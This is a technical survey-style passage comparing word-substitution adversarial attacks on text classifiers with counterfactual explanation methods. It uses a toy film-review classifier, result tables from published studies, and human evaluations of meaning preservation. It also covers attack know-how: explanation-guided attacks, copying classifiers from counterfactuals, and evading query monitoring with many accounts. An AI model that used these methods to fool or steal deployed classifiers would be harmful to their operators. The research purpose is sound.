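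The film classifier can illustrate this if only two words may vary. The sentence is "A long … with a … cast", the noun is "film" or "sequel", and there are four adjectives to choose from. These are the scores:

| | superb | excellent | splendid | dreadful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **film** | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.1 | −2.3 |
| **sequel** | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −3.6 |

The positive label has two explanations: "film" with "superb", and "film" with "excellent". Neither word in a pair is enough without the other. The three counterexamples are single words: "sequel", "splendid" and "dreadful". Any sentence containing one of them gets a negative label.

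The theorem is that every explanation breaks every counterexample, meaning that the two conflict. "Sequel" conflicts with "film", which is in both explanations, and "splendid" and "dreadful" each conflict with "superb" in one explanation and "excellent" in the other. If an explanation and a counterexample did not conflict, a sentence could contain both. The explanation would guarantee a positive label and the counterexample a negative one, but the classifier gives each sentence only one label.

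Each list also determines the other. Someone who knows only the three counterexamples can work out the two explanations. To break all three, the noun must not be "sequel", so it is "film", and the adjective must be neither "splendid" nor "dreadful", so it is "superb" or "excellent". The same method gives the counterexamples from the explanations.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested this on small networks that told two handwritten digits apart, with every pixel either black or white. For one picture of a 5, they let 20 pixels vary and kept the rest fixed. They found 20 explanations of one pixel each, and a single counterexample that set all 20 pixels to white. Fixing any one of these pixels at black guaranteed the label "5", so changing the label required turning all 20 white. They chose small patches because the number of explanations can grow exponentially. Their algorithm also relies on NP-hard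 checks, so listing every explanation for a whole film review, with dozens of candidate replacements per word, would usually be impractical.

Ignatiev and colleagues define an adversarial example as the counterexample closest to the original, with all other features left as they were. For "A long film with a superb cast", with distance measured in changed words, the same three flips as before are adversarial examples. Even "dreadful" counts, because the definition requires only the closest input with a different label. Freiesleben calls such an input a counterfactual. Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations therefore both fall on the counterexample side of the theorem. Both break a list of words sufficient to guarantee the label, so the theorem does not show that they are opposites of each other.

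### A definition by size

In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) explicitly depart from Freiesleben and define an adversarial example by the size of the change. Their training method reuses unfinished counterfactuals, and they treat an edited input as adversarial if no single feature has changed by more than ε. The model doesn't have to misclassify the input or change its prediction. They base this definition on the original idea of an adversarial attack as a change too small to perceive, which makes sense for inputs like images. If nobody can see the change, the true label is very unlikely to have changed, so readers don't need to relabel the input.

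No word swap is imperceptible in that way. If ε allows one changed word, it allows both "splendid" and "dreadful". In the synonym embedding, a limit of 0.3 would allow "splendid" and exclude "dreadful", but only because people's judgements about meaning were already built into the distance. For text, a limit on the size of a change is therefore another constraint on meaning, and it can be wrong in the same ways.

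## Can one search program both attack and explain?

TextFooler returned "splendid" for the film sentence because Jin and colleagues gave it only synonyms to choose from. The rest of the program doesn't depend on that choice. It would delete words, rank them and submit edited texts in the same way if someone wanted an explanation instead of an attack. Five settings make the difference:

| Setting | Usual choice for an attack | Usual choice for an explanation |
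|---|---|---|
| Candidate set | Synonyms, or other words close in meaning | Any word that fits, including antonyms |
| Meaning constraint | Minimum similarity, same part of speech | None, or only a check that the text reads naturally |
| Eligible inputs | Texts that the classifier labels correctly | Any text |
| Stopping rule | First wrong label | A chosen label, sometimes with a minimum probability |
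| Presentation | Only the edited text, with no sign of the change | Both texts, with the change pointed out |

Presentation happens outside the program. An attacker submits only the sentence with "splendid", while a developer reads it next to the original to see which word changed.

### The greedy search with antonyms allowed

With "excellent" and "splendid" as candidates for "superb", the greedy search returned "A long film with a splendid cast" after ten queries. Suppose we add antonyms from a dictionary, so that "dreadful" joins the list, and switch off the similarity checks. Deleting words gives the same importance scores as before, so the program still tries "superb" first. It now submits three edited sentences:

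| Candidate | New score | Probability of "negative" | Label flips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 1.1 | 0.25 | no |
| splendid | −0.1 | 0.52 | yes |
| dreadful | −2.3 | 0.91 | yes |

Two candidates flip the label, so the result depends on how the program chooses between them. Under TextFooler's rule, it returns the sentence most similar to the original, which would still be the one with "splendid" if the similarity measure keeps synonyms close together. If the program instead picks the candidate that lowers the score most, it returns "A long film with a dreadful cast" after eleven queries. A stopping rule that requires a probability of at least 0.9 has the same effect. Allowing antonyms is therefore necessary but not sufficient to get "dreadful".

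The eleven queries produced both an attack and an explanation, but the program kept only one of them. Altmeyer and colleagues keep both when they train classifiers on numerical data. Their search saves an unfinished counterfactual as an adversarial example and then continues until the counterfactual is finished, so the adversarial examples require almost no extra computation.

An attacker has no use for an edit that corrects a classifier's mistake, but a developer would want to see it, so it matters whether the search includes texts that the classifier already mislabels. The TextAttack library skips them by default, while Pope and Fern included them when they tested CLOSS. One review says that "some good movies" keep you in front of the television, then complains that this one has no highs or lows. RoBERTa wrongly labelled it positive, and changing "good" to "decent" corrected the label.

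### Attack programs without their constraints

Pope and Fern compared CLOSS with attack programs because they could find no counterfactual method with published code. They ran BAE, TextFooler and PWWS both with and without the constraints that are meant to preserve the true label. The texts were 1,000 short IMDb reviews and question-passage pairs from QNLI, and no program could change more than 15% of the tokens. The table shows how often each program failed to flip RoBERTa's label:

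| Program | IMDb, with constraints | IMDb, without | QNLI, with constraints | QNLI, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 69.4% | 16.6% | 34.6% | 6.8% |
| TextFooler | 22.3% | 12.7% | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| PWWS | 14.6% | 12.1% | 22.7% | 16.0% |
| BERT-Attack | not run | 6.3% | not run | 6.7% |
| HotFlip, tuned | not run | 7.1% | not run | 3.4% |
| CLOSS | none to remove | 4.2% | none to remove | 5.1% |

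On the reviews, removing constraints reduced failures most for the programs with the strictest ones. BAE's failure rate fell by 53 percentage points. PWWS's fell by only 2.5 points, but the only constraint removed from it was a ban on changing stop words. So when a constrained attack fails, edits that the constraints rule out may still easily change the classifier's prediction.

In the unconstrained runs, TextFooler and PWWS still chose from synonyms, so they could not have used "dreadful". BAE, BERT-Attack and HotFlip, like CLOSS, were not limited to synonyms. The tuned HotFlip failed less often than CLOSS on QNLI. With BERT as the classifier, it failed on 4.5% of the reviews, compared with 4.1% for CLOSS and 22.2% for BERT-Attack.

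Tuning also cut HotFlip's failure rate on the reviews with RoBERTa from 37.0% to 7.1%. The tuned version keeps 100 edited texts at a time instead of 10, and requires each new version of the same text to change a different position. Tuning improved HotFlip more than removing the constraints improved TextFooler. A comparison between an attack and an explainer can therefore reflect the effort that went into each program as much as its purpose.

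CLOSS still produced better edits on the reviews. With RoBERTa, it changed 3.1% of the tokens and its texts had a perplexity of 72. BERT-Attack came closest, changing 4.4% with a perplexity of 78, while the tuned HotFlip changed 5.1% with a perplexity of 122. Removing the constraints from BAE, TextFooler and PWWS raised perplexity in eleven of the twelve comparisons across both datasets and both classifiers, but never by more than 13%. The averages cover only successful flips, and the unconstrained programs flipped more of the difficult texts, which may explain part of the rise.

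Removing the constraints also raised BAE's queries per review from 142 to 424, because many more candidates reached the classifier. CLOSS used 558 queries per review and also needed gradients.

Pope and Fern also asked eight people to rank edits of 100 reviews by grammatical correctness, with two people judging each review. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.54 for CLOSS, 1.68 for BERT-Attack and 2.50 for HotFlip. CLOSS's lead over HotFlip was statistically significant. Its lead over BERT-Attack was small, so an attack program run without its constraints produced edits nearly as grammatical as those of CLOSS, an explainer.

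The judges ranked only grammar and weren't asked whether the true label had changed, so the study can't show how many of the edits were adversarial examples. Some of CLOSS's own edits must have been. In a review that opens with "absolutely fantastic!", CLOSS turned "this underrated movie" into "thisecrated movie", which changed the classifier's label to negative. Readers would surely still call the review favourable. In another review, changing "one of the best" Columbo episodes to "one of the worst" was enough to change the label, although the review still called the plot ingenious and the supporting actors excellent. Readers might well disagree about whether that review is still favourable.

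### An attack against prompted language models

*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) treats HotFlip as an explainer from the start, because attack methods already look for small edits that change the label. The study compared it with CLOSS, Polyjuice and the two FIZLE prompts, which were given to GPT-4-Turbo. Each method tried to flip a BERT classifier's label on 1,000 short film reviews from SST-2 and 1,000 question-passage pairs from QNLI. HotFlip and CLOSS could change up to 30% of the tokens, and CLOSS ran without optimised embeddings. Similarity in the table is 1 minus the normalised Levenshtein distance, so higher values mean smaller edits.

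| Method | SST-2 flip rate | SST-2 similarity | SST-2 perplexity | QNLI flip rate | QNLI similarity | QNLI perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, naive prompt | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided prompt | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

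On SST-2, HotFlip made the smallest edits but produced the least natural text, and it flipped fewer labels than either GPT-4-Turbo prompt. On QNLI, it flipped more than twice as many labels as the better of the two prompts. Pope and Fern's edits suggest that a QNLI classifier relies heavily on words shared by the question and the passage. In one question, changing "Luther's last sermon" to "Luther's new sermon" flipped the label. HotFlip can detect this dependence from the classifier's gradients, but the text alone gives a language model no evidence of it.

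GPT-4-Turbo is an old model, and the prompts gave it no chance to check its edit and try again. Wang, Wang and Feldhus's later results with iFlip suggest that repeated attempts alone would raise the flip rate. The low figures on QNLI are therefore weak evidence about what current language models can do. The study is better evidence that access to the classifier can matter more than whether a method was first designed as an attack. HotFlip and CLOSS, which both had that access, had the two highest flip rates on QNLI.

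BAE looks much worse in another comparison. *FitCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline for explanations and found that it flipped 47% of labels on SST-2 and 19.5% on AG's News. FIZLE with the language model Llama 3 8B flipped 95.5% on SST-2. These rates don't come from one shared classifier, because each language model also classified its own edits. From a simple reading of Pope and Fern's test, one would expect that BAE's meaning constraints held it back, since it also made the smallest edits in the comparison. Its word-level distance on SST-2 was 0.09, against 0.52 for FIZLE with Llama 3 8B.

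### Can an attack algorithm explain anything?

Gilo and Markovitch argue that attack algorithms can't be used for explanation, because an explanation has to produce plausible text that people can understand and an attack doesn't. An attack also has to keep the true label fixed, which an explanation doesn't have to do.

This is a fair description of some attacks. HotFlip's output on SST-2 has a perplexity of 653, about twice the 310 that Wang and colleagues measured for original SST-2 texts, although the two studies used different samples. A person who asks why a review was classified as negative learns little from a garbled sentence. But other attacks already restrict their search to natural text, for example by limiting perplexity or taking candidate words from a masked language model. In Pope and Fern's study, people ranked BERT-Attack's output almost as high as CLOSS's for grammaticality.

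A plausibility requirement can also be added to an attack that lacks one. For example, the GPT-2 filter that Gilo and Markovitch use in TCE-Search would also work on HotFlip's candidates. TCE-Search resembles an attack in some respects. On long texts, it deletes each sentence in turn and measures how much the target label's probability rises, which is TextFooler's deletion test applied to sentences.

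To test the filter, Gilo and Markovitch asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether a text was a film review. The average was 3.66 for 50 original texts and 3.33 for the edited versions. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test on 50 texts could easily miss a modest loss of quality.

*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) gives a more direct counterexample, using images. Goldwasser and Hooker run something close to an attack on a compressed representation of the image instead of changing pixels directly, which restricts the search to a much smaller space of images. They used this method to explain classifications of handwritten digits and faces. A masked language model similarly restricts a text search by proposing words that fit the sentence.

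Gilo and Markovitch's objection therefore applies to an attack with its usual settings, not to the underlying algorithm. It is still a good reason not to present the output of an unmodified attack program as an explanation.

### Explanations that guide an attack

Attacks can also borrow from explanation methods. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses the explanation method LIME to rank words for a hard-label attack, where deleting one word at a time reveals too little. The program hides random combinations of several words and records the label each time. It then fits a linear model to predict the label based on which words were visible, and uses each word's coefficient as its importance score.

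The film classifier shows why hiding several words helps. "A long superb film with an excellent cast" scores 2.7, and deleting any one word leaves it positive, so every deletion looks the same to a hard-label attacker. Now suppose the attacker tries all sixteen ways of hiding or showing "long", "superb", "film" and "excellent":

| Word | Positive labels when visible | Positive labels when hidden | Difference |
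|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | +0.375 |
| excellent | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | +0.375 |
| film | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | +0.125 |
| long | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | −0.125 |

An unweighted linear fit gives exactly these differences as coefficients. They rank the two words of praise highest and also show that "long" counts against the film, although the classifier never returned a score. LimeAttack would need too many queries to try every combination, so it tries only as many as the text has words.

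It then replaces words with synonyms from the same kind of embedding that TextFooler uses. Because it has no score to measure the progress of each edited text, the beam search keeps some of the texts most similar to the original, some of the least similar, and some chosen at random.

Zhu and colleagues allowed 100 queries per text and accepted only edits that changed less than 10% of the words. Against BERT, LimeAttack flipped 29.2% of the MR sentences, compared with 27.0% for the best of four earlier hard-label attacks. On AG's News the figures were 14.6% and 13.7%. These gains are small, but the explanation does help. In a separate test with up to 1,000 queries, attacking words in the order LIME ranked them flipped 39.3% of the MR sentences, compared with 30.1% for random order. When the attacker could see the classifier's scores, LIME had no significant advantage over simple deletion.

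Human judges checked 200 of the edited MR sentences and agreed with the original true label 76.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the unedited sentences. Most of the edits therefore seem to have been real attacks rather than changes of meaning.

The same kind of importance list can guide a counterfactual search. When Llama 3 8B chose the important words itself under the FIZLE method, it flipped 93.5% of AG's News labels with a word-level distance of 0.61. When Wang and colleagues instead gave it words that SHAP had ranked highest for a BERT classifier, the flip rate rose to 98.0% and the distance fell to 0.27. One reason may be that, for 64.5% of the texts, Llama's own list included at least one word that did not appear in the text.

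LimeAttack has to query the classifier to build its explanation. If an operator publishes word importances with each decision, an attacker gets them without extra queries. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) describes an attack that uses explanations to choose which words to replace with synonyms, and warns that explanations reveal a system's weaknesses to all of its users.

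### Copying a classifier from its explanations

Someone who collects many counterfactuals can try to build a copy of the classifier. For a linear classifier with numerical inputs, a single exact counterfactual may be enough. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* for distance measures that vary smoothly, such as ordinary straight-line distance. The direction of the shortest route to the flat boundary then reveals all the weights up to a common factor, and the endpoint determines the bias because it lies on the boundary.

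In DeepFool's solution for the film sentence, for example, the counts of "superb", "dreadful" and "excellent" change by −0.15, +0.18 and −0.14. These changes are proportional to the words' weights of 1.6, −1.9 and 1.5, with the signs reversed, so anyone who saw the full list of changes could rebuild the classifier.

The result is different if distance is the sum of the absolute changes. The closest counterfactual then changes only the count with the largest weight, by adding 0.63 of a "dreadful", which reveals much less. Otto and colleagues prove that p + 1 counterfactuals are enough in such cases, where p is the number of features. That is 10 for the film classifier's nine weighted words, but 50,001 for a vocabulary of 50,000. Real text edits change whole words and reveal even less. An attacker who sees that "splendid" flips the label learns that it has a lower weight than "superb", but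 not how much lower.

Copying a more complex classifier requires training a model to imitate it. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) sent personal records to neural networks, collected a label and a counterfactual for each record, and trained a copy on both. They measured *fidelity*, the share of new inputs on which the copy and the original give the same label. The ranges below cover attackers with different amounts of knowledge about the original network, and two ways of generating the counterfactuals.

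| Dataset | 250 queries with counterfactuals | 1,000 queries with counterfactuals | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 92% | 94–95% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 90–91% | 92–94% | 71–85% (1,192 queries) |
| Default Credit (missed payments) | 98% | 98–99% | 89% (4,948 queries) |

The comparison with label-only copies probably overstates the advantage of counterfactuals. Those copies were 76.1% accurate on Adult and 77.9% on Default Credit, almost exactly what a program would score by always predicting the more common label. They seem to have learned very little, and better training might have narrowed the gap. Counterfactuals do correct the imbalance between labels, because each query adds one example from each side of the boundary. The high fidelity after 250 queries is impressive whatever the baseline.

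The attacker in these tests knew what typical records looked like. When Aïvodji and colleagues sent random records to the Adult classifier instead, fidelity after 1,000 queries fell to between 84% and 86%. Returning several different counterfactuals for each query improved the copies. This is a problem for operators, because Wachter and colleagues recommended providing varied counterfactuals to help the person asking.

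For text, the closest evidence comes from research on model compression. In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" classifiers to imitate larger "teachers" from very few examples. One student learned from eight IMDb reviews, and another from four reviews and four counterfactuals, which GPT-4o wrote and the researchers checked against the teacher. Accuracy was 71.4% without counterfactuals and 83.5% with them. When training also matched the networks' internal layers, the figures were 76.0% and 86.1%. With 512 examples, the advantage disappeared and both kinds of student scored about 91%.

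Hamman and colleagues explain the benefit with *Fisher information*, which measures how much an example helps to estimate a model's weights. In logistic regression, an example to which the teacher gives probability p contributes in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest on the boundary, at p = 0.5. In the film example, this value is 0.18 for the original sentence and 0.25 for the version with "splendid", but only 0.08 for the version with "dreadful", because the classifier is so sure of it. By this measure, an edit that barely crosses the boundary reveals more about the weights than one that changes the sentence's meaning outright.

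A second argument applies to curved boundaries. If the student gives the same outputs as the teacher on a text and its counterfactual, both models' boundaries must cross the line segment between those two texts. Close pairs therefore keep the student's boundary near the teacher's, provided there are enough pairs to cover the boundary's whole length.

The students learned from the teacher's probabilities, which someone trying to steal a model might not have. The gain shrank considerably when Hamman and colleagues removed these probabilities. A model would be harder to copy if the service returned only labels and counterfactuals, though the tests on personal records suggest that copying is still possible.

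### What an operator gives away

A single explanation can help an attacker. Lowd and Meek's spam attack first had to search for a one-word change that flips the classifier's output, and a one-word counterfactual provides that change without the search. If the edit leaves the true label unchanged, as "splendid" does, the explanation is itself a working attack on that text. An operator could show only edits like "dreadful", which a spammer can't use because they change what the message says, but that would also hide the classifier's mistake from the person who most needs to know about it.

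An attacker who collects many explanations can train a copy of the classifier and search for attacks on it without sending the operator more queries. The edits won't always work on the original, but Liu and colleagues showed with SEP-Attack that attacks developed on substitute classifiers can work well even when none of the substitutes is a copy of the target.

Aïvodji and colleagues doubt that the usual defences would stop the copying. A watermark, a hidden pattern of behaviour that identifies a stolen model, helps only if the thief offers the copy to the public. Monitoring can flag suspicious query sequences, but their attack needs only a few hundred ordinary-looking queries, which the thief can send in any order and from several accounts. A limit on explanations per account would slow an honest auditor and do little against a thief with many accounts.

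## Do people agree that the meaning stayed the same?

Only readers can tell which flips are attacks, and researchers who introduce an attack have usually asked a few people to judge the edited texts. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler preserves both a text's meaning and the label people give it. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced the genetic attack, reported that people labelled the edited texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, counted only two participants in TextFooler's evaluation and 20 in the genetic attack's. Larger evaluations have mostly been less favourable. Their results also vary widely, largely because some researchers asked about the meaning and others about the label.

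### The corrected attack rate

Suppose an attack flips the labels of 80% of the texts, and readers find that 40% of the flipped texts still have their original true label. The corrected attack rate is then

flip rate × share of flips that keep the true label = 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32

Of 1,000 texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, the attack flipped the classifier's label on 800, but only 320 of those are adversarial examples. The other 480, or 48% of all the texts, are either counterfactuals or nonsense. In the counterfactuals, the edit changed the true label as well, as "dreadful" does in the film sentence, so the classifier's new label may be right. The nonsense texts have no true label.

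The corrected rate describes only one run of one program, so the classifier may be easier to fool than the rate suggests. If the program stops at "dreadful", the film sentence counts as a failed attack, even though "splendid" would have fooled the classifier. A program that could consult readers during the search would have continued past "dreadful".

### Asking about meaning

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, ran TextFooler against BERT and the genetic attack against an older recurrent network, using film and business reviews. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 successful edits and showed each one to ten people, next to the original and with the differences highlighted. People rated how far they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues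 set an average of 4 as the minimum for success, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, but many readers would probably also call the edited review negative.

People's answers depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues found that people tend to call two texts "similar" if the texts share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. Earlier researchers often asked about similarity, which may explain some of their better results.

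*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) examined single substitutions instead of whole texts. Hauser, Meng and colleagues attacked BERT on AG's News and Yelp with four programs and took 100 substitutions from each program. Five people saw each substitution in a short stretch of text and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it preserved the meaning. The average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree") for 24% of TextFooler's substitutions, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

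Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how many edits consist only of acceptable substitutions. If p is the share of acceptable substitutions and q(i) is the share of edits that change i words, the estimate is

q(1) · p + q(2) · p² + q(3) · p³ + …

If each word substitution independently has a 24% chance of passing, 5.8% of two-word edits and 1.4% of three-word edits pass. The estimated pass rate over all edits was about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE.

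The formula assumes that substitutions in the same text are good or bad independently of each other. Hauser and colleagues think this makes its estimate of how many edits pass too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes. The estimate could instead be too low if good substitutions cluster in texts whose words have many synonyms. In the extreme case where each text has only good or only bad substitutions, 24% of three-word edits would pass.

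In most tasks, preserving the meaning is also a stricter requirement than preserving the true label. Replacing "film" with "sequel" changes the meaning but not the sentiment. Occasionally, a substitution preserves the meaning but changes the true label. Morris and colleagues give the example of changing "why" to "wherefore" when the classifier separates modern from early modern English.

### Asking about the label

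In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether people attack text classifiers better than programs do. They asked 43 people to flip a RoBERTa classifier's labels on 170 IMDb reviews by substituting words, while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. Participants could see which words mattered most to the classifier and how each change affected it. A separate group then rated the sentiment of the edited reviews from 1 to 5. Each review had three or four raters on average, and a mean rating below 3 counted as negative and one above 3 as positive. The last column below is the corrected rate, which is the product of the first two columns.

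| Attacker | Flip rate | Flips that kept the sentiment | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| Particle swarm attack | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |

The rates may be slightly too high, because Mozes and colleagues left out texts with an average rating of exactly 3. People preserved the sentiment least often, even though they were told to preserve the meaning. They needed only 10.9 queries on average for a successful flip that kept the sentiment, so they may have started by replacing the words that carried the opinion.

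TextFooler does much better here than in the tests of meaning, and one of its edits suggests why. A reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies" they had seen, and TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". The new phrase is praise on its own, but people who read the whole edited review still gave it the lowest possible sentiment rating. In a long review, the surrounding text can keep the true label the same even when an edit reverses the meaning of a phrase.

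Short texts give less protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues used reviews of at most 50 words from three sentiment datasets and nine attacks on DistilBERT. Their 378 participants labelled single texts as positive or negative without knowing which ones a program had edited. They agreed with the dataset's label for 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the edited ones. In another part of the questionnaire, they compared edited texts with the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning had survived. These are the results for seven of the attacks:

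| Attack | Readers agree with the original label | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| Genetic attack (faster version) | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm attack | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.7 |

TextFooler and the genetic attack both take their candidate words from a synonym embedding. People assigned the original label to texts edited by these two attacks almost as often as to unedited texts. They did so less often for texts edited by the three attacks that use masked language models.

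Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers would give 28% of the edited texts a different label. But readers also disagreed with 11% of the labels on texts that nobody had edited. Suppose edits reverse the sentiment of a share c of the texts, and readers make mistakes equally often before and after an edit. Then

0.719 = (1 − c) · 0.888 + c · 0.112

which gives c ≈ 0.22. For BAE the same calculation gives 0.43, but agreement of 55% is also close to what guessing would produce. BAE's edits may have reversed the sentiment of many texts or just made them impossible to judge.

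Changing more words lowered the meaning ratings but had no detectable effect on whether readers gave the text its original label. This makes sense because every extra substitution can damage the meaning, while the sentiment often depends on one or two words.

Meaning may be unusually easy to preserve in sentiment classification. In fact-checking, any detail can decide whether a claim is true. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that took replacement words from a masked language model and could also delete words. Evaluators found that only 7% of its fact-checking edits preserved the meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. These were the worst results of any team in that evaluation, but nearly all the edits targeted a classifier trained to resist attacks, which may have required more drastic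 changes.

### One attack, four corrected rates

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) included human checks in *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark for language models. They kept an edited text only if at least four out of five people agreed on its label and that label matched the original. TextFooler's flip rate on SST-2 fell from 95.4% to 9.0%.

Wang and colleagues say that around 90% of adversarial examples change the meaning or mislead people, but that figure includes texts that people never judged. Automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of the texts, either for failing to fool other classifiers or for having more than 15% of their words changed. A text that fools only one classifier can still be a good attack on that classifier. People rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the remaining texts, which is still a high share.

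Morris and colleagues built readers' judgments into the search. They found that people, on average, agreed the meaning had stayed the same at a similarity of 0.90 for word embeddings and 0.98 for sentence embeddings. They then reran TextFooler with these thresholds and a grammar checker. On MR, the average meaning rating rose from 3.37 to 4.18, and the flip rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%.

TextFooler's corrected rate therefore depends heavily on the standard:

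| Study | Texts | Flip rate | Corrected rate | What the edit had to satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozes and colleagues | IMDb | 99.4% | 92% | Readers see the same sentiment |
| Morris and colleagues | MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | Strict similarity thresholds and a grammar check |
| Wang and colleagues | SST-2 | 95.4% | 9.0% | Readers see the same label, few words change, and other classifiers fail too |
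| Hauser and colleagues | AG's News | 85.0% | about 3% | Every substitution preserves the meaning |

The last rate is the flip rate multiplied by Hauser and colleagues' estimate of 4%. Only the first rate is a correction in the sense used here, and it covers long reviews, where the label is hardest to change by accident. The 10.6% rate is probably too low even as a measure of edits that preserve meaning, because Hauser and colleagues found that such strict thresholds also reject substitutions that readers accept.

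### Why automatic checks fail

Ordinary embeddings often place antonyms close together, and a stricter similarity threshold doesn't necessarily help, since an antonym can be closer to a word than a true synonym is. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Tosun and Ezerceli, 2026) reports this problem from building a database of Turkish synonyms. TextFooler's synonym embedding largely avoids it, but *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) points out that such embeddings depend on existing word lists to identify antonyms.

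Antonyms are only part of the trouble. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took words that TextFooler had changed in AG's News and generated 30 candidates for each of them in three ways. They then sorted the candidates with WordNet. The table gives the average number of each kind:

| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms in the right sense | Synonyms in another sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the same word | Everything else |
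|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym embedding | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Chiang and Lee treat every substitution outside the first column as invalid. That is too strict for judging whether the true label changed, because a near-synonym missing from WordNet may preserve the label. WordNet may also miss opposites, so the real number of reversals could be higher. Still, the table shows that the later checks have many doubtful substitutions to filter out.

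Chiang and Lee scored how well similarity in the synonym embedding separates true synonyms from other substitutions, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.98 for antonyms, but only 0.63 for synonyms in the wrong sense, such as "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". It was 0.43 for other forms of the same word, so raising the similarity threshold favours ungrammatical forms over real synonyms.

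Sentence similarity is worse at catching reversals of meaning. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms, the Universal Sentence Encoder's similarity score fell about as much as it did with synonyms. Even replacing words with random common ones usually left the score above 0.80, and many attacks use a minimum of about 0.85 or lower.

A simplified encoder shows why one decisive word has so little effect. Suppose the encoder averages the vectors of a sentence's n words, and these vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other. Replacing one word with an unrelated one then leaves a cosine similarity of

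(n − 1)/n

This is 0.86 for a sentence of seven words and 0.98 for one of 50. The formula does not take into account whether the word decides the label. Real encoders are more complicated, but they can behave similarly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about a grant programme that are identical except that one says funding "may be available" and the other says it "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

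The thresholds also vary between papers, sometimes for the same attack. Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.7, but Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues give it as 0.5. The genetic attack requires 0.75. When Morris and colleagues ran both attacks' search methods under TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search flipped 95.0% of labels and TextFooler's flipped 91.1%. TextFooler's higher published flip rates therefore came from looser constraints, not a better search.

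A fixed threshold can allow more or less change depending on which versions of a text the attack compares. Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so small permitted changes can add up to a large one. When they made it compare each version with the original at the same threshold, its flip rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

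### Counterfactuals that readers don't see as flipped

Programs that generate counterfactual explanations have the opposite problem, because an edit can change the classifier's label even though readers would still give the text its original one. The usual scores don't show when this happens. For example, McAleese and Keane counted a counterfactual as valid whenever the classifier's label changed (f(x′) ≠ f(x)), whatever the true label was. In the evaluation of *iFlip*, people and language models rated the quality of the edits but did not judge which label the edited texts should have.

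A counterfactual explanation only has to describe the classifier, so this is not a mistake. But someone who sees an edited review under the heading "negative version" may assume it really is negative. Developers also use the same programs to create extra training data, where a wrong label does direct harm.

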